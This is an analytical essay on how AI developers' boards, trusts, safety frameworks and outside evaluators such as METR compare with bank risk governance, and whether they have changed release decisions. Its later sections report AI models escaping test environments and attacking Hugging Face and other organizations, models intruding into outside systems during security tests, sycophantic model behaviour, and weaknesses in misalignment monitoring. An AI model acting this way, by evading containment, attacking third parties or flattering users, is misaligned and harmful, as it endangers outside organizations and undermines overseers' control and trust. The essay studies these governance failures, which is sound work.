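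The public benefit duty is also hard to enforce. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, a shareholder would need about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million, to sue over it, and someone with that much invested probably wants the company to earn more. A person harmed by a model can't sue under this duty.

Ordinary company law already requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. In 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, killed three people. Its board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors go ahead. An AI developer's directors could face the same claim, though the standard is low enough that a board receiving mediocre safety reports has probably met it.

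### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power, so it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for first-round investors.

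In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake produced $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

In theory, a cap can make investors more cautious. Suppose the company could either follow a careful plan certain to return $500 million on that stake, or take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of returning $10 billion and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1 billion on average, twice as much as the careful plan. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the gamble is worth only $100 million on average and the careful plan is better. This works only when the cap is within reach. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold, with a cap at a hundredfold, wants growth as much as any other investor. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Sam Altman, the chief executive,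 apparently said in 2021 that these were down to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if that meant losing money.

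### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many no doubt admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. By the night of November 21 the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and most of them left the board.

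The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but almost all of the company's employees would have left if the board had stood by its decision. Still, this is not a clean test of whether a mission-bound board can stop a release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Holding back one model for three months would also threaten employees' wealth much less than the dismissal did, so a board might well be able to do it.

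The episode is better evidence that such a board is weak when it depends on management for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair disputed her account and pointed to the WilmerHale review. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, mostly from material another executive had given him.

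OpenAI's directors had only a colleague's memo and their own suspicions. A bank's directors could have asked the chief risk officer whether the safety processes worked and told internal auditors to check the memo's claims. OpenAI's directors never gave the staff a convincing explanation, and it is hard to see how they could have when so little had been independently verified.

### What the attorneys general obtained

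In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake, and Microsoft held 27%, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to block the restructuring, and they negotiated its terms for more than a year.

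The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the usual public benefit duty, which is to balance the two. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also demand safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within the applicable risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

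On paper, OpenAI has a body that can stop a release that shareholders want, a power the White House accord does not require its board committees to have. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the restructuring plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but that attempt arguably supports Weissman's point.

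Among other gaps, the agreement doesn't define "safety issue", so someone has to decide which rule applies. For example, executives could have called GPT-4o's flattery a matter of product quality, on which directors may weigh profit.

The two boards can also be nearly identical. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the company's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) allowed a year to meet that requirement. The other directors can sit on both boards, in effect supervising themselves. Those who do must take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's chief compliance officer.

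The foundation's wealth could also make a conscientious director feel torn about delaying a release, even one who doesn't care at all about investors. At OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion at the time, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would have $6.5 billion less to spend on curing diseases or its other causes.

The committee's access to information may be the biggest weakness. Kolter receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else that board is given about AI safety. If executives don't tell the board about a problem, Kolter won't learn of it through this arrangement either. The agreement gives the committee no staff of its own, but it lets the nonprofit use the company's employees, models and research free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what it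 reasonably needs. The committee could use this clause to borrow testers and computing power for its own checks, which would bring it much closer to a bank's risk function. But the testers would still depend on the company's executives for pay and promotion.

The attorneys general now act a little like supervisors. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine such deals, but not to examine a model. Its lawyers know charity law well, but there is no particular reason to expect them to spot a badly designed test for bioweapon risks.

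### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and funded it in its early years, sued over its turn toward profit. He wanted a court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to undo the for-profit company. NPR reported that the defendants might also have had to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk had argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied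 that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

No court has yet ruled on what OpenAI's mission forbids. The case also shows how odd private enforcement of a charity's duties can be. The plaintiff was a former donor who owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts were unconditional, which would have left him no charitable trust to enforce. Most people with an interest in how OpenAI behaves never donated to it and would have had a weaker claim.

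### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company and is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust's "Class T" stock let it elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

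Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Bernanke has first-hand experience of bank supervision, but none of the four made a career of building or testing AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

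The trust has sometimes been slow to use its power. It is entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and it had not named a replacement by October 7, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust lacked a working majority for more than four months, because it had chosen only three of the six remaining directors and the charter then in force normally let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie.

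The trustees also cannot stop a release themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's securities filing, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and by then a company that releases models every few weeks could have launched the next one. The trust does get advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

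The weakest point of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has always been how others can change it. Anthropic said from the start that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside could tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic still hadn't disclosed the terms in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

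Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, clarified how the company divides voting power. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share follows the public vote, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no expiry date. Employees other than the founders get a class of stock with votes on a few matters.

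Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, Wall Street has very little power over the trust, but the people whose work it is meant to check can set it aside. They would need only a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overturn their board's decision. Founders and employees can be the wrong people to judge whether their own model is ready, even if they are sincere, though supporters could fairly reply that the founders created the trust and that many employees joined because they care about safety.

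### Companies without a mission

Companies can also give up public benefit status fairly easily. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, founded in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Hardly anyone outside the company noticed for over a year. Delaware once required a two-thirds shareholder vote for this change, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless a company's charter requires more. The board must propose the change first, so the trust's choice of directors could matter here.

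Google DeepMind has no mission written into its legal form. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind's leaders now answer to executives at Alphabet, an ordinary company, so Alphabet has to be able to defend any decision to hold back a model as good for its own interests. DeepMind is the only company here without a mission-bound board, but it started out with the most bank-style governance because Alphabet already had auditors and an audit committee.

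### Drift toward profit

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift," in which a company becomes less ethical than most of its owners would like. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it is careful and $110 if it is careless, and carelessness does $30 of harm to strangers for every share. A buyer who plans to be careless offers $105 a share. A small shareholder's decision won't change the outcome, so each may as well sell for the extra $5, even if most would have voted against the careless plan.

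*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and doubted that their structures would withstand it. Anthropic's founders' share now blocks the most direct route, a takeover, because no buyer can gain control of the company without the founders. It doesn't stop pressure from people the company depends on. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but its job offers decided the outcome. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and would still owe the money if its board held back a flagship model for six months. Some suppliers are now also shareholders. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Broadcom, which provides equipment and offers to finance some of the payments for it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on November 20.

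A board can drift even when its directors aren't greedy. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could cite that mission to argue for delaying a powerful model, or for releasing it quickly before a less careful rival releases something similar. The mission doesn't settle that argument unless the board has also agreed how much risk it will accept, as a bank's board does.

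### What a stock market listing adds

According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation when it listed. The listing brings controls similar to a bank's. Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its financial reports. From its second annual report, management must assess whether the company's financial controls work, and outside auditors must normally give their own opinion. The board needs an audit committee of independent directors, with a procedure for handling employees' complaints about accounting.

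Because the founders hold most of the votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company," which Nasdaq excuses from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors. Nasdaq proposed requiring them in 2013 but withdrew the plan, so internal audit, the third line of the three lines model, was optional under its rules even for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

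These controls exist because investors lose money when accounts are wrong. They cover safety only where a safety problem becomes a financial one, or where the company has misled investors about it. Still, a 2% fall in the share price of a $1.5 trillion company erases $30 billion in market value, which is enough to attract shareholder lawsuits if the company had claimed safeguards it didn't have.

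If an engineer's mistake made a billing program count $400 million of sales twice, Anthropic's finance staff, its audit committee and an outside accounting firm would all have legal duties related to catching it. Those duties would not require anyone to look for the same mistake in the program that scores a model's answers about nerve agents.

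## Whether risk structures have changed decisions at AI companies

A developer may have a risk officer in name only, one who does the job as described, or one whose objections have changed what the company did. The public evidence gets thinner at each step. Developers publish their policies, occasionally let outsiders check how the policies work, and seldom say who argued against a release and was overruled.

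### What developers promise on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of these structures. It scores the safety frameworks that 12 developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework got 0% for a practice it never mentioned, 50% for a decent description with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments such as "we will."

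The 12 developers' median score for risk governance was 20%, with a range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. None had an established central risk function to coordinate its work on AI risks, though Nvidia got half marks for having teams with authority to intervene. Seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Only G42, based in Abu Dhabi, described a formal risk committee of managers, and the researchers' own organization had helped G42 write its framework.

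Developers did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They had mostly written down how executives would decide, without giving anyone independent a part in the decision. OpenAI, for example, scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and makes recommendations, although OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

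A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the 12 companies would score 75%. This weakens the claim that such governance is impractical for an AI developer, because each of those provisions is something a developer has already promised.

The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Google DeepMind got 12% for governance even though its parent, Alphabet, has internal auditors and an audit committee. Meta and Amazon also have internal auditors, so their zeros mean only that their frameworks give the auditors no role. A good score can also mislead. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually publish them.

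The scores are also becoming outdated. Three of the seven companies that scored zero on internal audit (OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia) have since signed the White House accord, so they should have some kind of internal checking team by the end of December. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored, and the new one is weaker in at least one respect. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A bank's board can also loosen its risk appetite, but its supervisor will ask it to explain the change.

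### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can't tell from a framework whether the people it names do their jobs well. The best evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which reviewed parts of two risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026.

The February report argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating AI research was low. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. The result is modest, but an outside reviewer got a developer to reconsider a published report.

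Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to July 15. It includes a section on the review a model goes through before Anthropic's staff start using it, and another in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether Claude is dangerous. Claude may well have made useful comments, but a model hiding bad intentions would presumably also have approved the assessment.

METR's first review of the August report appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident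 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

The absence of a major harm is weak evidence that the structures work if the models have been too limited to cause one. Similarly, a bank's risk department has yet to prove itself if the bank has avoided large trading losses because its traders have very little money to trade with. At Anthropic, the potential for harm grows every few months, since each new model can do more than the last.

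### A factor of nearly two

METR's November work dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

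The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

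METR's own estimate for October was about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With a range that wide, nobody can say with much confidence whether Anthropic is above or below two. Risk managers usually handle such uncertainty by acting early. A bank that can't afford to lose more than $1 billion might set an alarm at $800 million, because its loss estimates could be wrong by a fifth. Anthropic's estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, so setting an alarm at 1.5 would have made more sense than debating whether an estimate of 1.97 meant the company was below two.

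In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that METR's publication may have prompted the change, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers had their own reasons to prefer the more cautious statement.

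### How much METR could see and say

METR's access differed a lot between these reviews. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the November work, METR saw extensive private data, and Anthropic could redact what METR wrote about it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore learned that an informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic's wording, but mostly has to trust METR's account of the reasons.

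Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. From October 15, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Preparing to share records with an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. METR had not ordered a wider search, but the company expanded its own to about 481 million transcripts and found no other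 incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Critics think that METR is too weak for the job Anthropic has given it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR itself discloses connections of a kind that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people.

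The complaint that outside evaluators lack authority is right. Amodei has compared evaluators like METR's to bank supervisors, but a bank can't ask the OCC to leave. The complaint about their independence is also fair, although METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point just before the company's share sale, when a captured evaluator would probably have waited.

Even a powerful and independent evaluator would have trouble knowing what to check, unlike an auditor examining a bank's capital, who knows what counts as capital. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or reject.

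### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted models for safety reasons. The clearest case of a framework working as intended is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic released the model with stronger protection for its weights and tighter filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards under its framework. But it couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, as it had for earlier models, so it applied them as a precaution.

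It has two flaws. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model weights. The responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the framework, was also Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders. A bank wouldn't let a founder who helps run the business also serve as its chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer belonged to the first or second line of defense.

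OpenAI had planned to release a model with downloadable weights in mid-July 2025. Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, noting that weights can't be taken back once they are out. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late. The company could also have used that time to improve the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for safety.

In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed its Mythos model and put very strong biological safeguards on its products, both at a substantial commercial cost. He says the safeguards followed worrying results in trials of how much the models could help people with dangerous biology, as well as some apparent attempts at misuse that the company blocked. Changing a product in response to a worrying test result is roughly how a risk function should work. Mowshowitz accepts that these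 decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

In other cases, companies have held back after something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after the wave of incidents in the summer of 2026.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented warning that failed to change a decision also came from OpenAI. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said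 that the company added no security measures. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

OpenAI published a technical account of the incident in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Executives therefore had a general warning from staff months ahead and specific evidence from the models' behavior weeks ahead, but neither was enough to prevent the attack.

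Part of the problem may be who makes these decisions. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer make many of the daily security decisions, while Altman isn't deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Neither Brockman nor the security chief is as independent as a bank's chief risk officer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it can't act on staff concerns that nobody reports to it.

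OpenAI responded fairly forcefully to the incident. It published the technical account, asked METR for an independent audit, paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing. Canceling a finished or nearly finished product is a much bigger sacrifice than delaying one, though OpenAI introduced new flagship models less than two months later.

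Then, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the investigation of the attack, and one of them was METR's technical contact for the audit. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't connect the dismissals to the incident or to METR. The contact says OpenAI told them verbally that the reason was how they had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak up. Forlini (2026) sets out both versions in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

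Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have to protect secrets, and safety staff can break rules like anyone else. But even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they may discourage warnings, because colleagues see only that people who dealt with an outside auditor lost their jobs. Bank rules wouldn't have helped much, since they protect the risk chief from summary dismissal but not the chief's staff. An independent review of the dismissals, with published conclusions, would help a good deal.

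Companies can bypass a review body. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had approved the tests. Microsoft first denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it.

### The computing power that OpenAI promised

A shortage of computing power can also hold back a safety team. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

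In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team soon afterwards.

The promise was generous but badly designed because OpenAI never published a schedule. It could have given the team 1% in the first year and still claimed to be on track. A promise of 5% each year, with the chief financial officer reporting the actual figure to the board every quarter, would have been much harder to neglect.

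### The cases together

| Case | Structure | Power used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Safety framework | Required stronger safeguards | Released with them |
| OpenAI, downloadable model (2025) | Safety tests; Altman announced the decision | Delay | Released about three weeks late |
| Anthropic, Mythos (2026) | Not public | Delay | Substantial commercial cost, according to Amodei |
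| Anthropic, next training run (2026) | Chief executive | Delay | At least six weeks lost |
| Anthropic, transcripts for METR (2026) | Outside evaluator | Access to records | Fourth incident found, search widened |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Not public | Cancellation, after the attack | Never released |
| Microsoft, GPT-4 in Bing (2022) | Joint safety board | None; Microsoft went ahead first | Tests ran without approval |
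| OpenAI, GPT-4o update (2025) | Expert testers | None; they could only comment | Released, then withdrawn |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Published framework | None | Released without the promised results |
| OpenAI, staff warnings (2026) | Emails to executives | None | Tests continued; models later attacked outsiders |
| OpenAI, computing pledge (2023–24) | Alignment team | None; it had to ask for chips | Far less than promised |

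Chief executives or founders usually made the decision to hold back a model, in the cases where the decision-maker is publicly known. Most people who tried and failed to change a decision could only complain. No independent risk officer or board committee in these cases is known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

That could mean it has never happened, or that it happens every month and nobody talks about it. The table is compatible with both, because it mostly lists things that companies wanted to announce or unhappy employees wanted to expose.

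### What the public doesn't hear about

Such a list can tell us little about how often executives listen to reviewers. Suppose that reviewers at each of two AI developers object to 40 planned releases or experiments in one year. Executives at the first company accept 30 of the objections and overrule 10, while executives at the second accept 3 and overrule 37. Each company announces three of the objections it accepted as proof of its caution, and one angry employee at each tells a journalist about an objection that executives overruled. The public sees three successes and one failure at both companies, although the first accepted ten times as many objections as the second.

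Even a full count of objections would leave out both the flaws that engineers fix before review and the risky releases that nobody questions and that happen to cause no harm.

Companies' formal disclosures don't show whether risk structures have changed decisions. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which AI risks they acknowledged. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes developers that were private at the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which tend to discuss misalignment more. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without managing it.

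### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a log of every serious objection to a release, a training run or the internal use of a model, with the date, the person who made the decision and what happened afterwards. The overruled objections matter most. If executives overruled six in a year and four of the models involved later caused trouble, the reviewers knew something the executives didn't. A year with no overruled objections could mean that the reviewers are very persuasive or that they have learned not to object.

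A log of objections and release dates needs a baseline, because software is often late for ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 1, a reviewer objects on February 20, and the model comes out on March 22. If models that draw no objections are typically ten days late, the review probably accounts for about 11 of the 21 days. To make this comparison, the company would have to record its planned dates before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them later.

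Companies could easily keep two other records. A list of the computing power that safety teams requested and received would have revealed the problem with OpenAI's computing pledge within months. Drafts of risk reports from before and after each review would show whether reviewers changed the conclusions or only the wording.

Employees may stop writing objections down if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them. US law partly addresses this problem for banks by generally keeping what they tell their examiners out of lawsuits, so that banks can be candid. AI developers have no examiners and no such protection, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could read a log of objections there and publish only the totals. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors catch up, but the number of objections its executives had overruled would not help a competitor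 build a better model.
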